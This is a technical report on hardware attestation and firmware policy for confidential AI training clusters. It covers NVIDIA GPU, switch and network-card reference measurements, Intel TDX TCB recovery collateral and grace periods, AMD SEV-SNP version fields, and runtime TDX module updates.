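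A strict policy treats a hold as a revocation and rejects the node. A lenient policy admits the node and records the warning. A third policy admits nodes that were in the job before the hold began but refuses replacements that run the held release. The verifier then needs a record of which nodes were already in the job, because it must check them all again after a crash. This third policy suits a long run best, since rejecting every affected node could stop the job over a hold that NVIDIA lifts a week later. It's a poor choice if NVIDIA has disclosed a flaw that attackers can use, and the hold status alone doesn't indicate whether there is one.

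The policy should read the certificate claims directly, because NVIDIA does not specify whether a hold alone changes the overall result to "failed". Version 3.0 of the claims gives a status and a revocation reason for each certificate chain. Version 2.0 gives only a true-or-false result for each chain and a general warning, so a policy has to infer whether the driver or the VBIOS is on hold.

### Hopper nodes on different firmware bundles

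The matrix has notes on two version boundaries for HGX Hopper boards, which carry eight H100-generation GPUs. Both concern nodes in NVIDIA's Secure AI modes. One of these modes, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them to one confidential virtual machine.

One boundary is at 1.7.0, which fixed the 1.6.0 fault that can drop a GPU off the server's internal bus. NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only with all eight GPUs and all four switches, so one missing GPU takes the whole node out of the job until someone reboots it. Attestation won't keep 1.6.0 nodes out unless NVIDIA withdraws the manifest, because the bundle is genuine and the fault doesn't alter its measurements. The operator has to exclude 1.6.0 by version or, better, update those nodes before the run starts.

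The other boundary is at 1.8.0. NVIDIA does not support returning a node from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the training software starts crashing on the first 300 of 2,000 nodes moved to 1.8.0, the operator can't restore the version that worked. It has to fix the software, run without those nodes, or wait for newer firmware. The first batch should therefore be no larger than the number of nodes the job can spare.

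A mixed fleet can become uniform again only by updating the nodes that still run the older firmware. Setting 1.7.1 as the maximum version would permanently exclude every updated node, and a repair can bring 1.8.0 into the fleet if the replacement board comes with it. The approved list should include both bundles until the last node has been updated.

The driver update also has to wait for the firmware update. NVIDIA launched Protected PCIe with a minimum of the 570 driver series and firmware 1.7.0, and raised the firmware minimum to 1.8.0 for the 580 series. Nodes on 1.7.0 and 1.8.0 can therefore all stay on a 570 driver, provided the matrix lists each driver and firmware pair. The operator can introduce a 580 driver once every node has 1.8.0.

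A GPU's report gives the VBIOS version instead of the bundle number, so the policy has to use VBIOS versions. On an H100 or H200, a rule of "1.8.0 or later" becomes VBIOS 96.00.D9.00 or later. The verifier also shouldn't be designed on the assumption that a node that has run 1.8.0 can never present an older version. "Not supported" may mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if a downgrade goes wrong.

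The ConnectX-8 network card also can't be downgraded below version 40.45.1020, according to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*. On the DGX B200, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU Blackwell server, downgrading from firmware bundle 26.07.1 fails for the retimers, the chips that clean up signals on the server's internal links. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* says this happens even though the retimer firmware has the same version number in the old and new bundles, so operators can't tell from that number which nodes can still be downgraded.

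### Two switches with one reference entry

On Hopper boards, the NVSwitch chips have their own manifests, with identifiers that begin with NV_SWITCH_BIOS. The switch firmware needs checking because in Protected PCIe mode the GPUs exchange data through the switches without encryption.

In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the switches sit in separate trays with their own processors. Each main part of a tray has a small security chip that holds a signing key and measures the part's firmware. These parts are the management controller, a programmable chip (FPGA), the processor's start-up firmware and two NVSwitch chips. The security chips send their signed measurements through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for this exchange, and the management controller collects them for an outside verifier.

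NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains how to compare device measurements with the reference files, which use the CoRIM format. The two NVSwitch chips in a tray share one entry, because NVIDIA expects them to run the same firmware except during brief update periods. If one chip has the new release and the other the old, neither release's file matches both. It is better to postpone the check until the update ends, so that a failure afterwards points to a stalled update. If the verifier instead accepted either file for each chip, a tray whose update stalled halfway would keep passing.

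The same problem can arise within a single part. Each part has two flash chips that hold copies of its firmware, and the reference file requires the copies to be identical. A tray with the new image in one chip and the old image in the other will fail attestation, even though both images are genuine. NVIDIA also ships the FPGA image with the management controller's update and puts the reference values for both in one file. An operator who updates only the controller gets a mismatch, unless the old and new packages contain the same FPGA image.

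### Network cards

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists reference files for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX files with the firmware.

A ConnectX-7 file has five entries. One gives the version of the measurement layout, and NVIDIA describes the other four as hashes of the firmware's successive boot stages. The file has no security version number, so a verifier can't use it to set a minimum version and needs the file for each release in the fleet.

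Withdrawing a bad release would also work badly for this card. According to the IETF wiki page, the file's signature traces to a certificate for ConnectX-7 manifests in general, valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. If NVIDIA revoked that certificate to retire one bad firmware release, the manifests of all other releases signed with it would become invalid. An operator therefore needs its own list of rejected ConnectX-7 versions. For GPUs, by contrast, NVIDIA assumes in its guidance that users can switch from a revoked version to another, which implies that it can withdraw one release at a time.

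NVIDIA's network files follow version 06 of the CoRIM draft, but version 07 removed two outer tags, and the wiki's example strips them before a standard tool reads the file. The ConnectX-7 entry also names NVIDIA as the maker but doesn't identify the product, so a verifier that stores many manifests together has to use the file's identifier to determine which card the entry describes.

### Parts without published values

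Some parts of an NVIDIA server have version numbers but no published reference values. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists seven kinds of firmware on the GPU tray, and the identifiers on the wiki page cover only two of them, the VBIOS and the NVSwitch firmware. The other five are for the tray's management controller, FPGA, PCIe switches, retimers, and the security chips that protect some of these parts. NVIDIA may have added reference values to the service since the page appeared in April 2025.

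| Part | Reference values from NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| GPU VBIOS, and GPU firmware that the driver loads | One manifest per release |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver in the guest | None in the GPU manifest |
| NVSwitch chips on Hopper boards | Manifests on the service |
| Firmware of the main parts of a GB200 switch tray | CoRIM files |
| Boot loaders and firmware settings of a GB200 switch tray | Signed measurements, but no entry in the tray's CoRIM files |
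| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9, BlueField-3 | CoRIM files |
| Older ConnectX cards | None listed |
| Management controller, FPGA, PCIe switches and retimers on the DGX H100 and H200 GPU tray | No matching identifiers on the wiki page |

Cards from other makers depend on those makers. The DGX H100, for example, also contains Intel Ethernet adapters.

A part's reference file may not cover all of the part's measurements. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value, so a pass covers only those in the file. To check the rest, an operator can record the measurements of a trusted node and compare other nodes with them. This detects differences between nodes but doesn't prove that the trusted node was sound.

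### Blackwell and Rubin in 2026

Blackwell GPUs use the same manifest format as Hopper, so an operator can keep its lookup procedure and add the new files. NVIDIA's documentation still defines the claim that checks the GPU's architecture as true for Ampere or Hopper, the two earlier generations, so anyone writing a policy for Blackwell should test what the verifier returns.

NVIDIA has lifted its 2025 limit of one B200 per confidential virtual machine. The first general release of its reference design for confidential containers, described in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, supports several per virtual machine, and the next release adds support for the B300. In the multi-GPU setup, all of a host's GPUs must belong to one virtual machine. If a policy rejects one GPU for an outdated VBIOS, the other seven can't train without it. On the DGX B200, the operator can't update only that GPU, because NVIDIA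 requires flashing the whole GPU tray.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, adds security version numbers to the network reference files. The ConnectX-9 file contains both firmware and security version numbers, so an operator can set a minimum version. NVIDIA says the card also reports the lowest security versions it requires, but the reference file doesn't include that measurement, so the operator has to supply its own expected value to check that a card would block a rollback.

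The Rubin racks' NVLink 6 switch chip also reports security version numbers, and NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* marks them as part of the chip's reference file. But NVIDIA's list of network devices with reference files on the public service doesn't include this chip. The RIM guide describes the GPU manifest format only for Hopper and Blackwell, while NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Vera Rubin among the platforms that support attestation. NVIDIA says several cloud companies have Vera Rubin racks running, so operators may encounter these gaps soon.

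Rack-sized systems also have to show that their parts belong together. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed this as an open problem in the summary of a June conference talk. Without such proof, a dishonest host could pass the verifier's challenge to an up-to-date GPU in another machine and return that GPU's report in place of one from its own outdated GPU. Version 3.0 of the GPU claims has an optional field that lists a GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips, which a verifier could compare with the switches' evidence to check that the GPU and switches belong to the same system.

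## When a version counts as out of date

A verifier gets an Intel node's status by looking the node up in Intel's signed list of TCB levels, and Intel keeps several editions of that list valid at the same time. Two verifiers can therefore reach different results for the same unchanged node on the same day, even if both check Intel's signature correctly. The evidence here comes almost entirely from Intel's service documentation, advisories and forum notices.

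### Intel's status labels

Intel's service documentation defines seven labels for a machine. Five of them are basic, and the other two are combinations.

| Label | Meaning | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The node has every fix that the loaded list enforces | Nothing needed |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected software may also need a change to close a known flaw | Fix the guest software, although the label stays |
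| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware or BIOS setting may leave a known flaw open | Change the setting |
| OutOfDate | The node lacks at least one enforced fix | Install the update |
| Revoked | Intel considers the platform untrustworthy | Remove the node |

The combined labels are ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded and OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded. The TDX module has a shorter set, with only UpToDate, OutOfDate and Revoked.

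A fully patched node can fail a policy that accepts only UpToDate. Intel's technical notes on attestation for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its older technology for protecting part of a single program, give examples. Several advisories lead to ConfigurationNeeded if hyper-threading, which runs two threads on each processor core, is on. An unlocked voltage-control register also leads to ConfigurationNeeded. Some other flaws lead to SWHardeningNeeded whether or not the software contains the fix, because Intel's collateral can't show how the protected software handles them. The relying party has to check that separately, for example by matching the guest's measurement to a build known to contain the fix.

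An UpToDate node can still have a publicly known flaw. Each level on the list has a date, and Intel's documentation explains the status in terms of advisories published after that date. Only advisories whose fixes attestation currently enforces can stop a level from being UpToDate, so the node keeps that status until Intel starts enforcing the fix in the edition that the verifier has loaded.

An old processor eventually counts as out of date even if it is fully patched. Once Intel stops servicing a product, it no longer assesses that product for vulnerabilities. From the next TCB recovery onward, the list gives the product no positive status and returns the marker INTEL-DOC-10001 instead. An earlier marker, INTEL-DOC-10000, appears after the general supply of updates ends, when Intel may still sell extended servicing. Both rules apply only if the verifier uses Intel's newest data.

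### Early and standard collateral

Intel releases the collateral for each numbered TCB recovery in two stages. Verifiers that request the "early" edition get it on or near the day Intel discloses the flaws. Verifiers that request the "standard" edition, or don't specify one, get it 12 months later.

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the dates and required updates for each processor family. The table shows them for 5th-generation Xeon servers.

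| Recovery | Early from | Standard from | Needed on 5th-generation Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | Nothing new |
| TCB-R 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | BIOS with new microcode, and TDX module 1.5.16 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | TDX module 1.5.24 |

Intel aims to make these changes at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, which is 8 a.m. the next day in Frankfurt.

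TCB-R 21 was the latest recovery on Intel's list in June 2026. On 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that a microcode update fixes, and wrote that another TCB recovery "is planned". The advisory gives no number or date for the recovery, and it doesn't cover 5th-generation Xeon.

Intel justifies the delay by saying that a cloud provider needs time to patch a whole fleet, and that customers may need time to patch their own workloads. Standard dates are also known a year ahead, so an operator can plan maintenance around them, whereas early data can make a node OutOfDate on the day the operator first hears of the flaw.

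Early data can also contain mistakes that Intel corrects before the standard date. In mid-May 2025, Intel released TCB-R 19 data that wrongly required a new BIOS for several processors, including 3rd-generation Xeon, when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel scheduled the correction for early August, which left correctly patched machines without the best status for almost three months. Operators then had to fetch new certificates and refresh their stored collateral. Verifiers on the standard setting weren't due to receive TCB-R 19 until May 2026.

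The argument against the delay is that it hides neglected servers. Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products, writes in *Act now* (2025) that the valid editions used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel kept outdated data valid for six months after the March 2024 recovery and for 12 months after the November 2024 recovery. Beekman calls these periods much longer than the industry's standard patching times.

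His sharper objection is that the provider often runs the caching service from which verifiers get collateral, and it could hand over the older edition. The signature would be genuine and the data unexpired. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature couldn't tell that a newer edition existed, so a provider could leave servers unpatched for a year without the customer noticing. Fortanix, which has an interest in selling verification, raised this with Intel in September 2024. Intel's documentation supports the argument by confirming that several editions are valid at the same time, and Intel later published the data needed to tell them apart.

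### Selecting a particular recovery

Intel's remedy was a signed list of recent recovery numbers with their dates. Every edition of the collateral already contained its number, the tcbEvaluationDataNumber. A verifier can now compare that number with the newest on the list and reject an edition that is too old for its policy. The sample list in Intel's documentation expires after 30 days, so a dishonest provider could replay an old list for only about a month.

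The verifier can also request an edition by number. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, describes why customers need this. If a fleet has installed the fixes for one recovery and a second recovery follows within 12 months, early data would enforce the second recovery, while standard data would still be at the one before the first. Neither edition matches the fleet's state, but a request with the first recovery's number returns the one that does.

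The number has to lie between those of the current standard and early editions. A request with a lower number returns "410 Gone", and one with a higher number returns "404 Not Found". A request that includes both a number and the early or standard option also fails.

On 1 March 2026, for example, the standard edition was TCB-R 18 and the early edition was TCB-R 21, so a verifier could choose any of the four editions from 18 to 21. A 5th-generation Xeon node that had only the TCB-R 18 fixes, with firmware unchanged since the end of 2024, was UpToDate under 18 and 19 and OutOfDate under 20 and 21. It was still UpToDate under 19 because that edition added no requirements for it.

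Fixing the number keeps the rules stable during a run, but only for a while. A verifier set to TCB-R 20 can download that edition until 10 February 2027, when TCB-R 21 becomes standard. After that, its requests fail, and it can use its last copy only until that copy expires. It then needs a deliberate rule for what to do next. If the software responds to the error by requesting the default edition, the policy moves to TCB-R 21 without anyone deciding to change it.

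### Three nodes on 4 December 2026

Suppose three 5th-generation Xeon nodes attest on 4 December 2026. The first has the firmware required by TCB-R 18 and nothing later. The second has the BIOS required by TCB-R 20 and TDX module 1.5.16. The third has the same BIOS as the second, but module 1.5.24. None of them needs a settings change. On that date, the standard edition is TCB-R 20, and the early edition is TCB-R 21 unless Intel publishes another recovery first.

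| Node | Standard setting | Early setting |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 18 firmware | OutOfDate since 12 August 2026 | OutOfDate since 12 August 2025 |
| TCB-R 20 firmware, module 1.5.16 | UpToDate until 10 February 2027 | OutOfDate since 10 February 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 firmware, module 1.5.24 | UpToDate | UpToDate, unless a newer recovery applies to it |

Only the node with module 1.5.16 changes status with the setting, but nodes like it may make up most of a fleet. Suppose 200 of 2,000 nodes have the TCB-R 18 firmware, 1,100 have module 1.5.16 and 700 have module 1.5.24. A policy that accepts only UpToDate rejects 200 nodes under the standard setting and 1,300 under the early one.

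Two of Intel's own products can differ in this way. According to Intel's documentation, its hosted verification service, Trust Authority, applies each new recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. A customer that uses Trust Authority would see the 1,100 nodes as OutOfDate, while a customer that verifies the same nodes itself with Intel's default collateral would see them as UpToDate. An operator and its customers need to agree on the recovery number as well as the required status before comparing results.

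A version can also go out of date during a run. If a 90-day run starts on 4 December 2026 under the standard setting, the 10 February 2027 boundary falls on day 68. If a crash forces the whole job to attest again on day 70, the 1,100 nodes that passed at the start will fail, assuming the verifier has refreshed its collateral by then.

Even the node with module 1.5.24 has known flaws. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three vulnerabilities in the TDX module that affect version 1.5.28 and earlier on 5th-generation Xeon, and rated the advisory high severity. The worst could let a privileged attacker inside a confidential virtual machine obtain information and higher privileges, although Intel rates the attack as highly complex. The module advisory doesn't mention a TCB recovery. Until Intel enforces the fix, the node remains UpToDate under both settings, and an operator that wants the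 newer module has to require it through its own rule.

This conflicts with Trust Authority's definition of UpToDate, which requires that "no known security advisories apply". The definition in Intel's service documentation is more accurate because it depends on which fixes attestation enforces at the time.

### How grace periods work

A grace period is a fixed time during which a verifier still accepts an outdated version. At first, Intel set one period for everybody. In the original SGX attestation scheme, each relying party sent its quotes to an Intel service, which returned the status. The machines were often anonymous clients that the relying party didn't control, and marking them all "out of date" on disclosure day could have cut off many users who had no chance to update. Intel therefore delayed the change.

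According to an older Intel article on grace periods, some software vendors wanted this wait to be longer or shorter, some wanted none, and some wanted it to vary with the service they were offering. A single Intel service couldn't reasonably meet all these requests, so Intel picked a default that satisfied most vendors.

Intel's Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the software that data centres use now, moved the decision to the customer, which downloads collateral and checks quotes itself. The older article says the updated data becomes the default "approximately six to eight weeks" after disclosure, but Intel's 12-month policy has replaced that figure. Someone who relied on the article would have expected the default data to enforce the TCB-R 21 fixes by early April 2026, about ten months too soon.

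The simplest way to add a grace period is to delay the collateral:

1. The operator downloads the current collateral the day before a new edition takes effect.
2. It updates the nodes while the verifier continues to use the stored copy.
3. It fetches new certificates for the updated nodes.
4. It loads the new collateral, which ends the grace period.

Updated and outdated nodes both meet the older list's minimums during this time. The collateral's 30-day expiry limits the grace period, although Intel may extend it. In the example above, an operator that downloads the standard collateral on 9 February 2027 could use it until 11 March. The 90-day run ends on 4 March, so nodes that crash before then could still reattest.

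One drawback of delay is that every workload served by the same cache gets the same grace period. Delay is also practical only for the cache's operator, often the provider in a rented cluster. A customer that wants a shorter period has to fetch collateral itself or check the recovery number.

Per-user rules remove both limits. Intel's verification library can return the date of the node's TCB level and the number of the edition it used, and each relying party can apply its own policy to them. One customer could accept a three-month-old level while another refuses it, even if their virtual machines run on the same server.

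Intel's Trust Authority documentation has a sample rule of this kind. It admits a node if its firmware is current, even when the label also calls for configuration or software hardening. It also admits an outdated node if its TCB level is less than seven months old, counted from the date of that level rather than the day a newer one replaced it. Suppose the TCB-R 20 level is dated 12 August 2025, when Intel disclosed the flaws. The rule would then stop accepting outdated nodes at that level on 12 March 2026. TCB-R 21 arrived on 10 February, so these nodes would get 30 days to update. They would have had no time to update if the next recovery had come eight months after TCB-R 20.

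An operator that wants the same grace period after every recovery can instead use Intel's signed list of recovery dates. The verifier checks the node against each available edition, from oldest to newest, until it finds one in which the node is OutOfDate, then adds the grace period to that recovery's date. The node with module 1.5.16 passes under TCB-R 20 and fails under TCB-R 21, so a 60-day grace period counted from TCB-R 21 would have ended on 11 April 2026.

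The library can also accept expired collateral, with a warning that the calling program can ignore. Ignoring it allows a grace period of any length but removes the 30-day limit on the data's age. Whoever supplies the collateral could then choose an edition from years ago, unless the policy also requires a minimum recovery number. The same applies to Intel's lists of revoked certificates, which are useful only if they are recent.

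### The missing advisory identifiers

A policy that accepts or rejects nodes based on their advisories needs a complete list of those advisories, but for about a year Intel's verification library returned incomplete lists.

Intel found the fault using the TCB-R 18 collateral of 12 November 2024. When the library checked the TDX module separately, it returned the right status but dropped the module's advisories. In Intel's example, it returned only five of the seven advisory identifiers for an OutOfDate node, omitting INTEL-SA-01036 and INTEL-SA-01099.

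A new library would not be ready until 2025, so in the meantime Intel copied the module's advisories into the list for the rest of the machine, at every level with a status other than UpToDate. Intel did the same for TCB-R 20, when the library could omit up to three advisories. The result depended on which part of the node was out of date.

| TDX module | Rest of the machine | List without the workaround | List with the workaround |
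|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Correct | Correct |
| Outdated | Current | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Current | Outdated | Correct | Some advisories repeated |
| Outdated | Outdated | Incomplete | Correct |

The workaround can't help when only the module is outdated, because the rest of the machine then matches the top level, which is UpToDate and so has no copied advisories.

The node with module 1.5.16 is in this position under the early setting. On 5th-generation Xeon, TCB-R 21 addresses two module advisories, INTEL-SA-01314 and INTEL-SA-01397. If an operator accepted OutOfDate nodes except those affected by INTEL-SA-01397, a verifier that still used the faulty library would probably get OutOfDate without that advisory's identifier and admit the node.

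The fault could therefore mislead operators whose policies list either forbidden advisories or the only advisories they tolerate, because a missing identifier can't violate either rule. Technicians who used the list to decide what to install could also have missed the module update. Policies that relied only on the status or date were unaffected, since the library reported both correctly. Intel's notices don't describe any machine that a customer wrongly admitted.

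Intel fixed the library in DCAP 1.24, released in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory about a flaw that causes the same library to omit security-relevant information. The flaw, which Intel rated medium severity, affects DCAP 1.14 to 1.23 and is fixed in 1.24. It appears to be the same fault, although the advisory doesn't mention the forum notices. An operator with an advisory-based policy should check the version of its verifier as well as its nodes.

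### How AMD signals outdated firmware

AMD leaves it to the relying party to decide whether a version is out of date. An SEV-SNP report contains version numbers but no status showing whether they are current, and AMD announces fixes in security bulletins. An operator has to convert each bulletin into minimum SVNs and add them to its policy. This comparison is based on AMD's specification and the bulletin quoted in Red Hat's bug report.

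With Intel, a node can become OutOfDate because the verifier refreshed its collateral, even if nobody changed the policy. With AMD, an outdated server continues to pass until someone raises the minimum version. This avoids a surprise rejection in the middle of a run, but if nobody reads AMD's bulletins, outdated servers can keep passing indefinitely.

The vendors' defaults don't set a uniform rule for a fleet with both Intel and AMD processors. If both vendors disclosed a flaw on the same day, verification with Intel's default collateral would start rejecting unpatched Intel nodes a year later, while unpatched AMD nodes would fail only when the operator raised its minimum versions. To treat them alike, the operator needs its own record of each fix, with the disclosure date, the version that contains the fix and the last day the verifier will accept older versions. The record also needs entries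 for NVIDIA GPUs.

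## Updating firmware underneath a running job

Operators have to install firmware fixes on out-of-date servers whose guests may be weeks into a training run. Some fixes take effect while the guests keep running, and others need a reboot that ends the guests. This section draws on Intel and AMD specifications, Linux kernel patches and the mailing-list arguments about those patches. The only timing comes from one developer's test of a prototype, which did not include a training job.

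### The version at launch and the version now

When firmware is updated underneath a running guest, the guest has two relevant versions, the one it started on and the one it runs on now. Intel's and AMD's attestation reports have fields for both. The TDX rows below are based on the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, and the SEV-SNP rows on the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

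| Field | Report | What it records | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | TDX | TDX components at guest launch | Not while the guest runs |
| TEE_TCB_SVN_2 | TDX | The TDX module running now | After a runtime module update |
| LAUNCH_TCB | SEV-SNP | Firmware and microcode at guest creation | Not while the guest runs |
| CURRENT_TCB | SEV-SNP | Firmware and microcode running now | When the host loads a new version |
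| COMMITTED_TCB | SEV-SNP | The lowest version the host can return to | When the host commits an update |
| REPORTED_TCB | SEV-SNP | The version behind the signing key | When the host commits an update or changes the setting |

The current version shows whether a flaw is open today, and the launch version shows whether the guest ever ran with it, which an update can't undo. A runtime update can't satisfy a policy that tests only the launch version, because that field stays the same until the guest restarts. A policy that tests only the current version treats a guest that spent a month on a flawed module the same as one that started yesterday on the fixed module.

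A workable policy sets minimums for both the current and launch SVNs, with a lower minimum for launch. For example, a 5th-generation Xeon guest may have started on TDX module 1.5.16 before the host moved to 1.5.24. A policy that requires at least the SVNs of 1.5.24 now and those of 1.5.16 at launch admits this guest but rejects one that started on a module older than 1.5.16.

The operator should also test which field its verifier reads. Intel's matching procedure takes the TDX components' SVNs from the quote, which holds two sets of them. A verifier that reads only TEE_TCB_SVN will keep reporting an updated node as outdated until the guest restarts.

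### Re-attesting during a run

If the host installs new firmware after a node attests, the verifier's stored result stays the same, and nothing prompts the guest to request another quote. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes this missing notification as a critical gap that forces customers to trust the cloud provider to update the TCB promptly.

According to the same assessment, microcode that the host loads at runtime doesn't show up even in new quotes until the host restarts the TD quoting enclave, the protected program that signs them. A node that already has a fix can therefore fail a policy that requires it.

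Re-attestation repeats the CPU and GPU checks from the node's first admission, but with the current policy and collateral, so the result can differ. If an AMD host's reported version has changed, the verifier also needs a new certificate, which the guest can get along with its new report if the host has stored it.

The CPU part of re-attestation can run without stopping the training software. The load on the verifier is modest. If 2,000 nodes with eight GPUs each re-attest every hour, the verifier handles about one CPU quote every two seconds and four to five GPU reports per second.

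The operator's update tool can trigger the check as soon as an update finishes, but this works only if whoever runs the host cooperates. Checking on a timer doesn't depend on the host's honesty. A dishonest host can't forge a quote, but it can refuse to pass on the request for one, so the policy should treat a missing quote as a failure after a few retries.

A failed re-attestation doesn't remove the weights and decryption key already in the node's memory. The key service can withhold the next key, and the operator can remove the node, but removing it stops a synchronous job until a replacement joins. Operators should decide how to respond to a failure before the run, because otherwise the verifier may stop the job over a node that is one firmware release behind.

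### What each Intel fix interrupts

Intel assigns each fix a class that indicates how to install it and what has to stop. A warm reset restarts the machine without cutting its power, and a cold reset cuts the power. Either reset terminates every guest on the server.

| Intel's class | What the operator installs | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| MCU | Microcode, at runtime | Nothing |
| SGX_E | A new version of one of Intel's own SGX enclaves | That enclave, while it reloads |
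| MCU_OSPL_SGX_TCBR | Microcode, loaded by the operating system | All SGX enclaves on the host |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Microcode, loaded by the operating system | Guests pause during a runtime update |
| TDX_M | A new TDX module | Guests pause during a runtime update |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | A BIOS image that contains the microcode | All guests, because the server has to restart |
| ACM_BIOS | A BIOS image with a new start-up module | All guests, through a cold reset |
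| ACM_SINIT | An update to Intel's Trusted Execution Technology | All guests, with a cold reset before attestation shows the fix |

The three classes that cover microcode for SGX enclaves, microcode for TDX and the TDX module can update without a restart only if the host's software supports the runtime method. Otherwise, the operator needs a warm reset. For the two microcode classes, the host must then load the microcode before it starts the first enclave.

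SGX fixes matter to a TDX fleet because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave. To make new microcode visible to attestation, the host tears down all its enclaves, runs the EUPDATESVN instruction and starts them again. The confidential virtual machines keep running, but the node can't produce a quote until the quoting enclave is back up. An operator should therefore avoid restarting the quoting enclave while a crashed job is re-attesting.

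A single fix can determine how disruptive a whole TCB recovery is. TCB-R 20, which Intel disclosed in August 2025, covers six advisories, four of which affect 5th-generation Xeon. Three of those four need only TDX module 1.5.16. The fourth, INTEL-SA-01313, covers a flaw in Intel's start-up code and is in the class MCU_BIOS_TCBR, so the operator has to flash the BIOS and restart the server before attestation shows the recovery as complete.

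TCB-R 21, from February 2026, contains two advisories for the same processor, and updating to module 1.5.24 is enough to address both. On a host that supports runtime updates, the operator can install the whole recovery without shutting down any guests.

Intel's table lists five recoveries, from TCB-R 17 through TCB-R 21. On 5th-generation Xeon, TCB-R 17 and 19 required nothing new, TCB-R 18 and 20 required a BIOS update, and TCB-R 21 required only a module update. Runtime module updates would therefore have avoided one of three interruptions, so an operator still has to plan for restarts.

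On 4 December 2026, 1,100 of the fleet's 2,000 nodes had TCB-R 20 firmware and module 1.5.16, and would fail re-attestation after 10 February 2027. The operator could update the module to 1.5.24 at runtime before that date, provided its verifier reads the current version. The 200 nodes with TCB-R 18 firmware need the BIOS update, so each has to leave the job to restart.

### Inside a runtime TDX module update

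The TDX module handles every switch between the host and a confidential guest, so no confidential guest can run while the module is absent. Linux handles this by pausing everything. Gao (2026), in *[PATCH v10 00/25] Runtime TDX module update support*, describes the Linux side, and Intel (2026) describes the module's side in its base specification. Together they give this sequence:

1. A tool on the host chooses a module image and checks it against Intel's compatibility file.
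2. The administrator passes the image to the kernel through its standard firmware upload interface.
3. The kernel stops ordinary work on every CPU, which pauses all guests.
4. The old module packs the state that its successor needs into a protected area of memory, which neither the host nor the guests can read, and shuts down.
5. A separate Intel loader, which the BIOS put in place at boot, installs the new module.
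6. The new module initialises itself on every logical processor.
7. It restores the saved state, the CPUs resume, and the guests continue.

Guest memory stays in place, encrypted under the same keys. Only the module's internal state passes from the old module to the new one, so guest size should matter little.

Both modules have to support the same format for that state. Each format has a handoff version, a number that the host requests when it shuts down the old module. A module built for version 11 can take over from one at version 10 if it can also read version 10. A module at version 11 may also write its data in the version 10 format and hand over to an older module, though Intel can build a module that doesn't allow this. The format rules alone don't prevent a return to an older release, so a policy should set a minimum for TEE_TCB_SVN_2.

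#### The 10-millisecond figure

Gao, an Intel developer, posted the first version of the Linux code in May 2025. In the replies to Gao, in *[RFC PATCH 00/20] TD-Preserving updates*, Sagi Shahar of Google reported updating the module while several virtual machines were running. The update took less than 10 milliseconds regardless of the number of machines. Shahar ran a modified version of the kernel's TDX self-tests, not a training workload.

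The figure applies only to that first version. Gao, in *[PATCH v2 00/21] Runtime TDX Module update support*, left Shahar's endorsement out of version 2 because the code had changed. The series had reached version 10 by 20 May 2026, so an operator should measure the pause on its own servers.

Even so, a pause of this size would delay a training job very little. In a synchronous job, a node that pauses for 10 milliseconds delays the other nodes by at most that much. If 2,000 nodes each update during a different training step, the whole run loses at most 20 seconds. With pauses ten times as long, it would lose at most a little over three minutes.

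#### Limits on runtime updates

A runtime update to the TDX module can change only the last part of its three-part version number. A host can go from 1.5.16 to 1.5.24 at runtime, but not from the 1.5 series to the 2.0 series.

Some updates within a series can't be done directly either. Intel publishes a file that lists the minimum starting version for each module release. If a release requires at least 1.5.20, a host on 1.5.16 has to install an intermediate release first or reboot. Mixed fleets are likely to have this problem because the nodes furthest behind need the most steps.

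The number of updates between reboots is also limited, because TDX logs every module it loads and the log has a fixed size. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs devices faux tdx host*, a file on the host shows how many updates remain, and once none remain, updates fail until the next reboot. Operators who update at runtime should monitor this number.

A third limit is that updating the module while the host is building a guest can corrupt the hash in the guest's attestation report. The module computes this hash in steps, covering everything the host loads into the guest. Between steps, the cryptographic library keeps an unfinished state, and a new module may use a different format for it. Elena Reshetova explained that the problem was still open because it came from inside the library. Her explanation is in the same thread as *Re* (Hansen, 2025), a message from the maintainer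 of the kernel's TDX code.

Kernel developers debated how much it matters if a firmware update during a guest's build makes attestation fail. Dan Williams of Intel summed up the position in October 2025 by saying that the guest gets built and the update completes, with just "the small matter" of attestation failures. The reply *Re* (2025) objected that this isn't small if confidential workloads can't pass attestation. In a training fleet, nothing leaks because the key service refuses the guest, but the operator sees a wrong measurement that looks like tampering and has to rebuild the guest to find out whether there was any.

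Intel's specification offers two remedies on modules that support them. The host can make the old module's shutdown fail while a guest is in a sensitive phase, or it can let the update proceed and have the new module report an error when it meets an incompatible hash state. In the second case, the host then rebuilds the guest. The first option can delay an update unnecessarily, because the old module can't determine whether the new one is compatible.

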